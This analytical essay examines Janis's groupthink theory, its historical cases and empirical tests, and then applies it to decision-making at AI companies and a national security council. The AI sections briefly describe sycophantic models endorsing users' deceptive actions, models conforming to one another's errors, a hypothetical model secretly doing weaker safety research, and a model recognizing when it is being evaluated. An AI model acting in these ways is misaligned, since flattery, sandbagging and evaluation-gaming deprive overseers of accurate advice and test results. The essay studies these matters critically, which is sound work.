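Janis published his idea in a 1971 magazine article, "Groupthink", and a 1972 book, *Victims of Groupthink*, which he revised in 1982. The article starts from Kennedy's question, "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis replied that stupidity was no explanation, because these were among the ablest people ever to serve in an American government, and he looked at the group instead. He chose a word that sounds like George Orwell's "newspeak" because he wanted it to be unflattering.

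The theory holds that certain conditions produce a strong drive for agreement in a group. This drive shows up as eight symptoms, which lead to defects in how the group decides. These defects make a bad outcome more likely, though not certain.

The first condition is cohesion, which Janis considered necessary but not sufficient. He added two further kinds of condition:

- Faults in the group's structure. Outsiders cannot reach it, its leader promotes a favorite option, it has no methodical procedure, or its members share one background and ideology.
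- A provocative situation. The group faces an outside threat and sees little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or it has lost confidence after a recent failure or because every option seems wrong.

Janis's 1972 version of groupthink included cohesion, insulation, leadership and procedure. He added similarity and stress after studying the Watergate cover-up, in which President Nixon and his aides hid the White House's part in a burglary. He added low self-esteem last.

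| Symptom | An example Janis gives |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Kennedy's advisers believed they could hide the American role even after news of the plan began to leak |
| Rationalizing warnings away | President Johnson's advisers expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to peace talks; if not, four more weeks would do it |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Schlesinger wrote down his moral objections to the invasion but did not raise them in the meetings |
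| Stereotypes of the enemy | The advisers assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force and that he could not suppress an uprising |
| Pressure on doubters | Johnson greeted one aide as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger later reproached himself for asking only a few timid questions |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara held widely different assumptions about the invasion plan while the meetings seemed to agree |
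| Mindguards, who shield the leader from bad news | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger not to push his objections any further, and Rusk did not pass on those of Bowles and two other officials |

Janis's final list has seven defects. The group considers too few options, often only two, and too few of its own aims. It doesn't examine the risks of the option it prefers or reconsider the ones it rejected. It searches poorly for information, favors whatever supports its choice, and makes no plans for setbacks.

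Janis also distinguished groupthink from fear of punishment. He thought that people who feel accepted by a group are less afraid to speak, so conformity out of fear falls as a group grows closer. In groupthink, a member comes to believe sincerely that the leader's proposal is sound. Schlesinger, the theory's most famous witness, fits this description badly. He never came to believe in the invasion and had already put his view in writing, but he said little in the cabinet room.

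### Why the missile crisis was his success story

Janis compared his failures with two successes. One was the Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild Europe after the Second World War, and the other was the missile crisis. The second comparison is the more valuable because the membership of the two groups was essentially the same. Neither the advisers' intelligence nor their fondness for one another can easily explain why they did badly in 1961 and well in 1962. Janis credited the changes that Kennedy had made in how the group worked, and he drew on them for his remedies:

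- The leader asks every member to be a critic, and accepts criticism personally.
- Leaders do not state their preferences at the start.
- Several groups under different leaders work on the same question.
- Members discuss the problem with trusted colleagues in their own departments and report back.
- Outside experts attend in turn and challenge the core members.
- At least one person argues against the majority at each meeting.
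- The group spends a whole session, if necessary, on a rival's warning signals and possible intentions.
- The group sometimes splits in two and then compares results.
- After a preliminary decision, it holds a "second-chance" meeting for remaining doubts.

Janis admitted that these steps have drawbacks. Open debate takes time that a crisis may not allow, criticism can hurt people, and bringing in outsiders makes leaks more likely.

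Several facts complicate the comparison between the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's advisers had learned from the first disaster to distrust confident assurances from the CIA and the military, and that lesson alone might have improved their decisions without any new procedure. The theory also predicts that time pressure encourages groupthink, but the group had nearly three months to consider the Bay of Pigs and less than a week to choose the blockade. The ExComm showed some symptoms of groupthink too. Members attacked Adlai Stevenson for proposing a trade, and people joined the coalition behind the blockade partly because of who else supported it.

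The psychologist Clark McCauley suggested in 1989 that the missile crisis involved two decisions. The group quickly agreed that it needed a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink, and then carefully considered which response to choose. It gave options such as doing nothing or relying on diplomacy much less attention than the choice between an air strike and a blockade. If McCauley is right, the same people showed groupthink in the first decision and avoided it in the second, within a week.

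### Politics, secrecy and bad information

Janis relied mainly on histories and memoirs, especially Schlesinger's. By the late 1990s scholars also had declassified documents, interviews and more memoirs. In 1998 Roderick Kramer, an organizational psychologist at Stanford, used this material to reexamine the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions and concluded that Janis had overstated the group's part in them. He argued that Kennedy judged the options mainly by their political consequences and most wanted to avoid a loss that would damage his reputation.

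A good deal in the records supports this. In February Bissell raised what officials called the "disposal" problem. If Kennedy called off the invasion, the exiles would come home angry and talk to the press, according to a chronology that the A-Mark Foundation reproduces. The State Department's historians also report that Kennedy feared being accused of throwing away the last good chance to save Cuba from communism. Cancelling therefore meant certain and immediate embarrassment, while going ahead only risked it. Glen Whyte, another critic of Janis, argued that groups in this position often gamble because people will take poor odds to escape a sure loss, a tendency that doesn't require pressure to conform.

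Politics also explains the changes that did the most military damage. Kennedy moved the landing and put off the second air strike to hide the American role, and each change made failure more likely. *Military Intervention* (Kessler, 2003), a dissertation by an American Air Force officer, applies a modified version of Allison's models to the invasion. Kessler calls the bargaining "Deniability Trumps Viability". He also finds that officials reasoned from past interventions. In Guatemala in 1954 a small CIA-backed force had brought down a government, and the agency largely repeated the method in Cuba. This is a Model II explanation because the agency relied on a routine it had used before.

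The group also had poor information. In November 1960 CIA planners concluded that even 1,500 to 3,000 men could not seize a beach with an airstrip without the Defense Department's help. By March the agency was proposing to do it alone with about 1,200, and apparently nobody told Kennedy about the earlier judgment. Secrecy kept out people who might have objected, including the CIA's own intelligence analysts and the State Department's Cuba desk. Taylor's inquiry found that the operation's managers had not always explained to senior officials the consequences of their decisions, and that the Joint Chiefs had seemed to approve a plan they had reservations about.

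Kennedy doesn't seem to have wanted only agreement, either. According to the A-Mark Foundation, he asked on 4 and 6 February whether the departments had settled their differences over Cuba, and he wanted to hear of any that remained. He also ordered several reassessments. Janis himself thought Kennedy asked more skeptical questions than anyone else, but criticized him for letting the CIA's representatives answer each doubt immediately, so nobody else took it up.

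The two accounts disagree about what would have happened in a more quarrelsome group. If Kramer is right, Kennedy would have faced the same political risks after a full debate and might have made much the same choice. Janis's account implies that somebody would have asked whether a swamp was a suitable place to start an uprising. That question would very likely have made a difference, since Kennedy cared about failure too. But politics explains the specific changes to the plan better than conformity does, and much of the isolation that Janis attributed to the group came from secrecy. Perhaps the best remaining evidence for groupthink is the mistaken belief that the invaders could fall back on guerrilla warfare, because Bissell had contradicted it in a meeting. But busy officials may have missed a new detail.

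### Nineteen crises

Janis had picked his cases knowing how they turned out, so they could illustrate the theory but not test it. *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987) examined a larger set of 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973. The researchers scored each crisis for the seven defects, and outside experts rated its outcome by its effect on American interests and on international conflict. Crises with more defects tended to end worse on both measures.

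This result supports only the last link in the chain, from bad procedure to bad outcome. It doesn't show that a drive for agreement caused the defects, since a rushed staff or an overconfident president could produce the same ones. Hindsight is another problem, because historians have more reason to look for mistakes when writing about a disaster than about a success. Anyone scoring procedure from their books will therefore tend to find more defects where things went badly.

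In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989), David Welch checked the study's best-documented case, the missile crisis, against newer evidence. He concluded that the sources behind the scoring were incomplete, and he questioned the study's criteria and conclusions. The study's three researchers replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989). Rescoring one case cannot overturn a pattern across 19, but if the case with the most evidence needed revision, the other 18 may contain similar errors. With so few cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and rescoring a few cases could move it above or below that threshold.

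*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) makes the link more credible. It examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, with outcomes rated by 21 foreign policy experts. The group's structure and its handling of information were both related to the outcomes. The situation, which Janis's theory treats as a source of groupthink, mattered very little. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), by the same two political scientists, examined what produced the defects in the 19 earlier crises. The five main conditions it identified included the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership and the lack of a tradition of methodical procedure, but not cohesion.

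### Comparing the famous cases

Philip Tetlock and colleagues made the most careful comparison of individual cases in 1992. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, James Esser's 1998 review of groupthink research, describes their method. The team studied ten decisions using a Q-sort, in which coders arrange a fixed set of statements about a group from least to most typical of it. The coders based their descriptions on particular histories. The team then compared each description with two ideal patterns, one of groupthink and one of a vigilant group that weighs evidence carefully.

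The comparison confirmed Janis's sorting of his own cases, five as groupthink and two as vigilant. It also classed the British cabinet's appeasement of Hitler as groupthink. Two other candidates that Janis had suggested did not fit: President Ford's 1975 rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship Cambodian forces had seized, and President Carter's failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Carter's group had been fairly vigilant and failed anyway, so a disaster by itself is poor evidence of groupthink.

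Tetlock's team also tested the causal chain statistically. The drive for agreement was strongly linked to structural and procedural faults, but only weakly to cohesion and a stressful situation. It was also linked to the symptoms of groupthink and the defects in decision-making. However, ten cases are few for a model with so many parts, and coders who rely on historians may adopt the historians' judgments, including any that Janis had influenced.

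McCauley's comparison shows how little the conditions predict when an analyst merely counts them. He checked eight decisions for eight conditions.

| Decision | Groupthink, in McCauley's view | Conditions present |
|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | Yes | 8 |
| Escalation in Vietnam | Yes | 6 |
| Missile crisis: a military response | Yes | 6 |
| Bay of Pigs | Yes | 5 |
| Escalation in Korea | Yes | 5 |
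| Pearl Harbor | Yes | 3 |
| Missile crisis: the blockade | No | 5 |
| Marshall Plan | No | 4 |

The totals were the same for the Bay of Pigs and the blockade, and they suggested a greater risk of groupthink for the Marshall Plan than for Pearl Harbor. Cohesion could not distinguish the eight groups either, because all of them were cohesive. The best predictors were insulation, a leader who promoted a favorite option, and members with similar backgrounds. McCauley also concluded that in two cases, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some members had gone along in public without being persuaded, as Schlesinger did. Janis had thought that members were normally persuaded.

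### Groupthink in the laboratory

Experiments can vary one condition at a time, unlike studies of past decisions. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies. In one, from 1977, Matie Flowers had groups play school administrators deciding what to do about an aging teacher who could no longer keep order. Some groups were made up of friends and others of strangers, and Flowers trained the leaders to be either directive or open. Each member had facts that the others lacked, so an observer could count how many the group mentioned. Groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions, while friendship made no difference to either.

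In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, groups had to decide the order in which to lay off six employees. When directive leaders stated their choice early, their groups usually adopted it, although members privately agreed with it less. Members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the opposite of what Janis's theory predicts. Two other experiments, from 1982 and 1994, also supported Janis on leadership, and another gave mixed results.

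The evidence that cohesion matters was much weaker. Of the seven studies that tested it, two found no effect, one found only the opposite of the predicted effect, and four found weak or mixed support. A 1994 analysis that pooled nine tests found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, perhaps because people who trust one another find it easier to disagree. Closeness based on personal liking may still harm decisions in larger groups.

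Cohesion may lead to poor decisions when a group is also under threat. In 1992, Marlene Turner and colleagues told some groups that a camera was filming them and that trainers would show the tape to classes if they did badly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions. In a further experiment, groups under the same pressure did better if the researchers had given them an excuse for failure in advance. The members of the first groups seem to have been protecting their image, which is close to Janis's view that groupthink helps people keep their self-esteem. Three of four studies on procedure also supported the theory. The only study of insulation had mixed results. Insulated groups considered fewer options and made worse decisions, but they felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often.

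These experiments are weak tests of a theory about presidents and their inner circles. The participants had little at stake and often had no history together, and in some studies the researchers created "cohesion" by telling strangers that their personalities matched. The symptoms are also hard to measure. One commercial questionnaire asks five questions about each of the eight symptoms. If the five questions measure the same thing, people should answer them consistently, but on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the eight sets scored between 0.02 and 0.46.

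The best recent review is harsher than Esser's. The management scholar Ramon Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, argues that the theory survives because it makes a good story. His main evidence is an experiment that Won-Woo Park published in 2000, which tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held up, seven had significant results in the opposite direction, and 14 showed no clear effect. Chance alone would make about one of 23 results look significant, so two successes are weak support, and seven reversals suggest that parts of the theory are backwards. Aldag has criticized groupthink since 1993 and is not neutral, but he accepts that Janis's remedies can help groups under great stress.

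### What survives

The strength of the evidence depends on how strictly groupthink is defined. In 1989 Janis insisted that an analyst must find practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions and the defects. By that standard groupthink is rare, and few studies have tested it. Esser preferred to treat it as a syndrome, which an analyst can recognize without finding every symptom. Many people use the word even more loosely. Aldag notes that Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, used it 15 times in his evidence to Parliament about the Covid-19 pandemic.

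The social psychologist Robert Baron argued in 2005 that the symptoms Janis described are real but occur more widely than Janis thought. Self-censorship, pressure on dissenters, and contempt for outsiders turn up in ordinary groups, including strangers who have just met and have nothing important to decide. Baron thought the symptoms arise whenever members identify with the group, a norm is forming, and people doubt their own judgment. If he is right, the symptoms are only weak evidence that a group will decide badly. Suppose 90% of groups that decide badly show the symptoms, as do 70% of those that decide well. Seeing the symptoms in a group with a 30% chance of deciding badly would then raise the estimate to only 36%.

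Directive leadership has the best support of Janis's conditions, because experiments and historical comparisons agree on it. A lack of methodical procedure has the next-best support. Insulation probably matters too, but the evidence comes mostly from historical cases, and in the 1961 Bay of Pigs decision it is hard to separate from secrecy. Cohesion alone predicts almost nothing, although Janis called it the central condition. It is therefore more useful for a forecaster to know whether a group's leader announces a preference before the others speak than how well the members get along.

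### When does agreement mean something?

Several other processes can make a group agree, and each calls for a different remedy. One is group polarization, in which discussion pushes members further in the direction they already leaned. *Group Decision Making*, a Lumen Learning textbook chapter, treats it separately from groupthink. Suppose five executives privately put the chance that a model is misaligned at 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 8%, an average of 4%. Even if nobody is silenced, most of the arguments they hear from one another will be reassuring, and the average might fall to 2.5%. Asking people to speak freely won't prevent this, but adding someone who starts from a different view might.

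*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) attributes both scandals to a related process, a "runaway norm", in which group members share an attitude, such as toughness towards Castro, and push it to extremes few of them would have chosen alone.

Groupthink is easy to confuse with obedience, in which people do what a superior wants whether or not they agree, and the group's feelings hardly matter. Paul 't Hart, a Dutch political scientist, found that President Reagan's aides in the Iran–Contra affair, which involved secret arms sales to Iran, guessed what he wanted and acted on it. They were more loyal to him than to one another. Nixon's aides may have been similar. Devil's advocates and second-chance meetings will do little in such a group unless the leader visibly wants to hear objections.

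Groups can also fail because their members disagree too much. Mintz and Wayne's *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making* describes groups with so many conflicting views that they cannot settle on a policy. Janis's remedies would make this problem worse.

People sometimes agree because the evidence points one way, but their agreement is valuable only if they reached it separately. Suppose an adviser judging alone endorses a sound plan 80% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time. Each independent endorsement doubles the odds that the plan is sound, so five of them raise the probability from 50% to 97%. If four advisers echo the first, the meeting looks the same, but the five endorsements count as only one and the probability is 67%.

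The best way to tell real agreement from conformity is to collect written judgments before anyone speaks. Leana could see that members had yielded to a directive leader only because she also knew their private views. Outsiders seldom have such records, and a group that has already agreed can't produce them honestly. A summary of Janis's book at Western Oregon University retells a story about Alfred Sloan, the longtime head of General Motors, who found that nobody at a meeting objected to a decision. He postponed the decision to the next meeting so that his colleagues would have time to find reasons to disagree.

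## Are AI companies prone to groupthink?

The conditions that best predict groupthink are a directive leader, weak procedure, similar members and few outside voices. Outsiders can't watch executives meet at the leading AI companies, so evidence of these conditions there has to come from resignations, contracts, open letters and the few outsiders who have read internal documents. Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, and it covers research staff better than the handful of executives who would decide what to do about a suspect model.

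### Janis's conditions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic share a background and, largely, a mission. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers still move between the two. Many early Anthropic employees and investors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and worried about AI long before most people did. The people who check the companies often come from the same circle. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, admitting that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. People with this background are unlikely to overlook the danger of a misaligned model, because they share that worry, but they are more likely to miss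 a problem that nobody in the circle thinks about.

Both chief executives announce positions before anyone has worked out the details. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported a month later that a METR team had begun to receive it. Sam Altman responded with the same promise for OpenAI, but the agreements OpenAI signed in November gave much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reads them as a retreat. Both pledges favored caution, and a directive leader can push a group toward caution as well as toward risk. A chief executive who opens a meeting by proposing a pause might win agreement with as little debate as one who proposes to continue. OpenAI's weaker agreements suggest that people there don't simply follow Altman,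 unless he meant less than he promised.

The companies have better procedures than Kennedy's advisers had in 1961. Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing Team that criticizes the company's own risk reports, which is close to Janis's advice to assign critics. METR (2025) read an unredacted draft of one of these critiques. But a procedure doesn't guarantee careful work. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, some of which had appeared since the model's release. Treating a missing answer as good news is the kind of mistake that a group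 leaning towards reassurance would make, but a single such mistake could also be a clerical slip.

Both companies keep secrets, often for good reasons, and this isolates their staff. Anthropic points out that some details of its safety work would help malicious actors and that others are commercially sensitive. But secrecy makes it hard for an employee with doubts to follow Janis's advice and test them on a knowledgeable friend elsewhere.

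Both companies are under constant time pressure, because rivals are only months behind and both are preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Anthropic filed for its sale in June and could be valued at nearly $2 trillion. But in studies of past decisions, a stressful situation has been a weak predictor of groupthink, and people who have worked under this pressure for years may handle it better than a group facing it for the first time.

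Janis also listed a belief in the group's own morality among the symptoms of groupthink. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that its staff understand the danger but believe they should get there first because no rival would act as responsibly. The belief could be true, but it is risky because staff can use it to justify almost any step that keeps the company ahead. They can argue that even a weakened precaution may be better than the rival's.

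### What happened to people who objected

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned, and the company dissolved the team. OpenAI had created it less than a year earlier to work out how to control superhuman AI, and had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) quotes Leike's complaint that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had also left after losing trust in the company's leaders.

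Other people who left may have had a financial reason to keep quiet. That month Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. After the report, Altman apologized and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. This silence is not groupthink in Janis's sense, because people who keep quiet for fear of losing their savings still know what they think. It is also easier to fix, since a company can quickly cancel a contract.

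In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop agreements that bar staff from criticizing them over risks, to create an anonymous channel to directors, regulators and independent experts, to accept open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels fail. California's 2025 law on advanced AI met some of these demands. It forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers with the power to act, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. It doesn't give the same protection to staff who tell journalists or outside research groups.

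In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an AI safety organization. They denied mishandling information and wrote that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied that they had committed a serious breach of trust and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

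Outsiders can't tell whose account is right, but the effect on the remaining staff matters more for predicting OpenAI's next decision. Weeks earlier, while still an employee, Korbak had said publicly that he was "deeply worried" about how hard it was becoming to monitor models through their written reasoning, according to the newsletter Transformer. Whatever he was fired for, his colleagues may now be slower to voice such concerns.

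### Open disagreement at Anthropic

Coxon announced his resignation on X in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He had worked at both companies and accused them of gambling with people's lives. Two senior Anthropic employees then agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superhuman AI. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems.

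Schlesinger kept his objections out of the cabinet room in 1961, but Hubinger and Marks published theirs under their own names and kept their jobs, at least in the days that followed. This is strong evidence against groupthink in its strict form, in which members believe they are unanimous and lose sight of the danger, because someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction has not lost sight of it.

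It is weaker evidence against the pattern McCauley saw in the missile crisis, where the group agreed quickly on the main course and then argued carefully about the details. An AI company would follow the same pattern if it debated safeguards thoroughly but spent very little time debating whether to build the next model. Coxon challenged the decision to build, and he left. Outsiders don't know whether anyone still at Anthropic has argued in a meeting for stopping.

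Resignations also change the group that remains. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would rather stop, and ten of them resign in one year, along with seven of the other 70. The share who would rather stop falls from 30% to 24%, although nobody has changed their mind or felt pressure to conform. A cautious researcher who resigns publicly therefore warns outsiders but makes the next internal vote a little less likely to favor caution.

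### Why most of them agree to race

Most people at AI companies keep building systems that many of them consider dangerous. Pressure to conform could explain this, but so could self-selection, money or a sincere belief that taking part is the best available choice.

With self-selection, employees already agree when they join, because people who think nobody should build superhuman AI rarely apply for a job building it. A company could test for this by privately asking new recruits for their views and asking again a year later. If their answers barely changed, the group would not be producing the agreement. If the answers shifted towards the leaders' position, and most of all among people who work closely with the leaders, groupthink would be a better explanation. No leading company seems to have published such a survey.

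AI companies have enormous financial incentives to keep up with competitors. If money mainly influenced people by making them forget the danger, senior employees should be the least concerned, because they usually own more shares. But Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one person's impression, and money can also influence decisions without changing anyone's beliefs, since a frightened executive can still approve the next training run. Marks blamed both commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

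People who sincerely believe that they are trapped in a race should support a slowdown that applies to everyone. Many signed the petition for tools to slow AI development, although signing is much easier than pausing. The companies also did not invent the fear of AI. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI with disastrous results, which is close to Hubinger's figure.

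Self-selection and sincere belief probably explain most of the agreement. Groupthink may explain why people so rarely question the belief that their own company would handle the technology better than its rivals. If a company sincerely believes it is in a race, proof that a rival had paused should make it much more willing to pause, whereas a group protecting its consensus would be more likely to find a new reason to continue.

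### Outsiders inside the companies

Janis advised groups to bring in outside experts to challenge the core members. Until recently, AI companies mostly asked outsiders to test models shortly before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that METR, Apollo Research and others had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. But METR said it had relatively little time with them, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the cause of the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

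Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators work inside their companies. The sources for Anthropic's terms are its own announcement, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The main sources for OpenAI's terms are Mowshowitz's compilation, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

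| Evaluator | What it may see | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal tools, with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, for a team of six | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions of some sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for a team of six over four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
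| METR, at OpenAI | Intermediate versions and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general principles, which give it time to fix problems first |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests, for six weeks | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
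| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

The principle about time to fix problems comes from Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

These evaluators will learn more about the models than about the people who decide what to do with them. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen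 the arrangements. But private doubts show up much more in conversations than in test results, and after the October firings an employee might hesitate to talk to an assessor at all.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, so readers will at least know that information is missing. Even so, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in early December that the limits might keep Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

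The most valuable term for a board may be the one in Transluce's agreement that sends its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors don't depend on the chief executive to pass on bad news. The weakest term for the hypothetical company's situation is the ban on publishing results about internal models, because the public would hear nothing about a suspect model that the company has not released.

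Gyges objects to the whole arrangement, arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority Anthropic can't revoke. He says an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to step aside. The objection about authority is hard to answer, since no published term seems to give an evaluator a vote or a place in the meeting where leaders decide. The closeness is less clearly a problem. METR needs people who know how these models work, and it published the error in Anthropic's survey despite its ties to the company. But critics from the same circle will probably catch a bad calculation more often than an assumption they share. A company that wanted both kinds of criticism could add someone from a field such as aviation safety or public health.

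### When the analysis comes from AI systems

Kennedy's advisers got their analysis from other people, but executives at an AI company can ask AI systems to summarize the evidence, draft memos and test other models. This gives a group new ways to agree too easily.

One of them is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared eleven models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with about 1,600 people, those who received sycophantic advice became surer that they were right and less willing to try to resolve a quarrel. They also rated that advice as better and trusted the model more. The experiments covered personal disputes rather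 than company decisions, but an executive who feels well advised by a sycophantic model has little reason to look for a critic.

Asking several models may not help much. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Weng, Chen and Wang found that models in a group conform to other models' wrong answers, depending partly on how many of the others agree. Models can also make the same mistake without seeing one another's answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were especially alike, even when the models came from different companies, so agreement among five leading models is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent sources.

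Leaders could also lack the evidence they need even if none of them censored themselves. If a model secretly did weaker work on safety research, as Agent-4 seems to do in *AI 2027*, leaders who relied on it could conclude that a safety problem is harder than it is, or that a three-month investigation would find nothing.

Testing a model for this is getting harder. Transformer reports that Astra recognizes evaluations more often than its predecessor did, and that Apollo found its pre-release test results hard to interpret for that reason.

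In the hypothetical case, the suspect model is also the company's best tool for analysis. If all the leaders read its summary of the warning signs before they meet, they may arrive with the same arguments and mistake this for independent agreement. They could reduce the risk by writing down their own estimates first, then using an older model or one from another company to review the evidence. A forecaster who learned that the chief executive had spoken first and favored continuing, and that everyone had worked from one AI summary, might raise the estimated chance of more monitoring from about 65% to 80%. If the forecaster instead learned that the leaders had recorded private estimates and heard the head of safety in person, the estimated chance of a pause might rise from 20% to 30%.

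The leaders should also give an AI adviser's criticism more weight than its praise. If the adviser endorses 95% of sound plans and 80% of unsound ones, its endorsement raises a plan's chance of being sound from 50% to only 54%, while its objection lowers that chance to 20%.

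## How would a national security council decide?

If the leaders of an AI company report a suspect model to the White House, they hand the decision to people outside the company. Congress created the National Security Council in 1947 to advise the president, who can overrule every member. The committee in *AI 2027*, by contrast, decides by vote. By law the council's members include the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of national intelligence advise the council.

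### From staff to president

Most issues never reach the council. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to George H. W. Bush, set up a hierarchy of committees in 1989, and every president since has kept a similar system. At the lowest level, officials from several departments meet to agree on the facts, write up the options and settle what they can. Disputes go to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, and then to the Principals Committee, where cabinet members meet without the president. The president usually hears only about issues the principals can't settle or can't act on alone.

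Officials at each level decide what the next level will read. Suppose a safety team's caveat ("the probes sometimes give false alarms") has an 80% chance of surviving each summary. After four summaries, it has about a 41% chance of reaching the president. If the president also hears from someone outside this chain, who independently has the same 41% chance of passing on the caveat, the chance that it reaches the president rises to about 65%.

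In a crisis, presidents often bypass the usual interagency committees, as Kennedy did with the ExComm. That saves time and preserves more caveats, but the outcome depends more on whom the president invites. In May 2025, Trump made his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, acting national security adviser as well, and cut the council's staff, which left fewer people to prepare options.

### Three ways to run advisers

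Haney's *Foreign-Policy Advising* (2005) traces the usual classification of advisory systems to Richard Johnson's 1974 study of the White House. Alexander George later applied the classification to foreign policy.

| Style | How advice reaches the president | Usual example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Through a fixed hierarchy that screens and summarizes it | Eisenhower | Screening can remove what matters |
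| Competitive | From rivals with overlapping jobs, who each press their own case | Franklin Roosevelt | It uses up the president's time, and the rivals fight |
| Collegial | From a team that debates the whole problem with the president | Kennedy after the Bay of Pigs | It takes skill to run, and the team may slide into groupthink |

Haney found that presidents in crises built hybrids of these styles. He also reviews other scholars who found regular changes over time. William Newmann showed that presidents tend to consult fewer people as their terms go on. On the issues they care about most, presidents control the pace, define the content and exclude participants.

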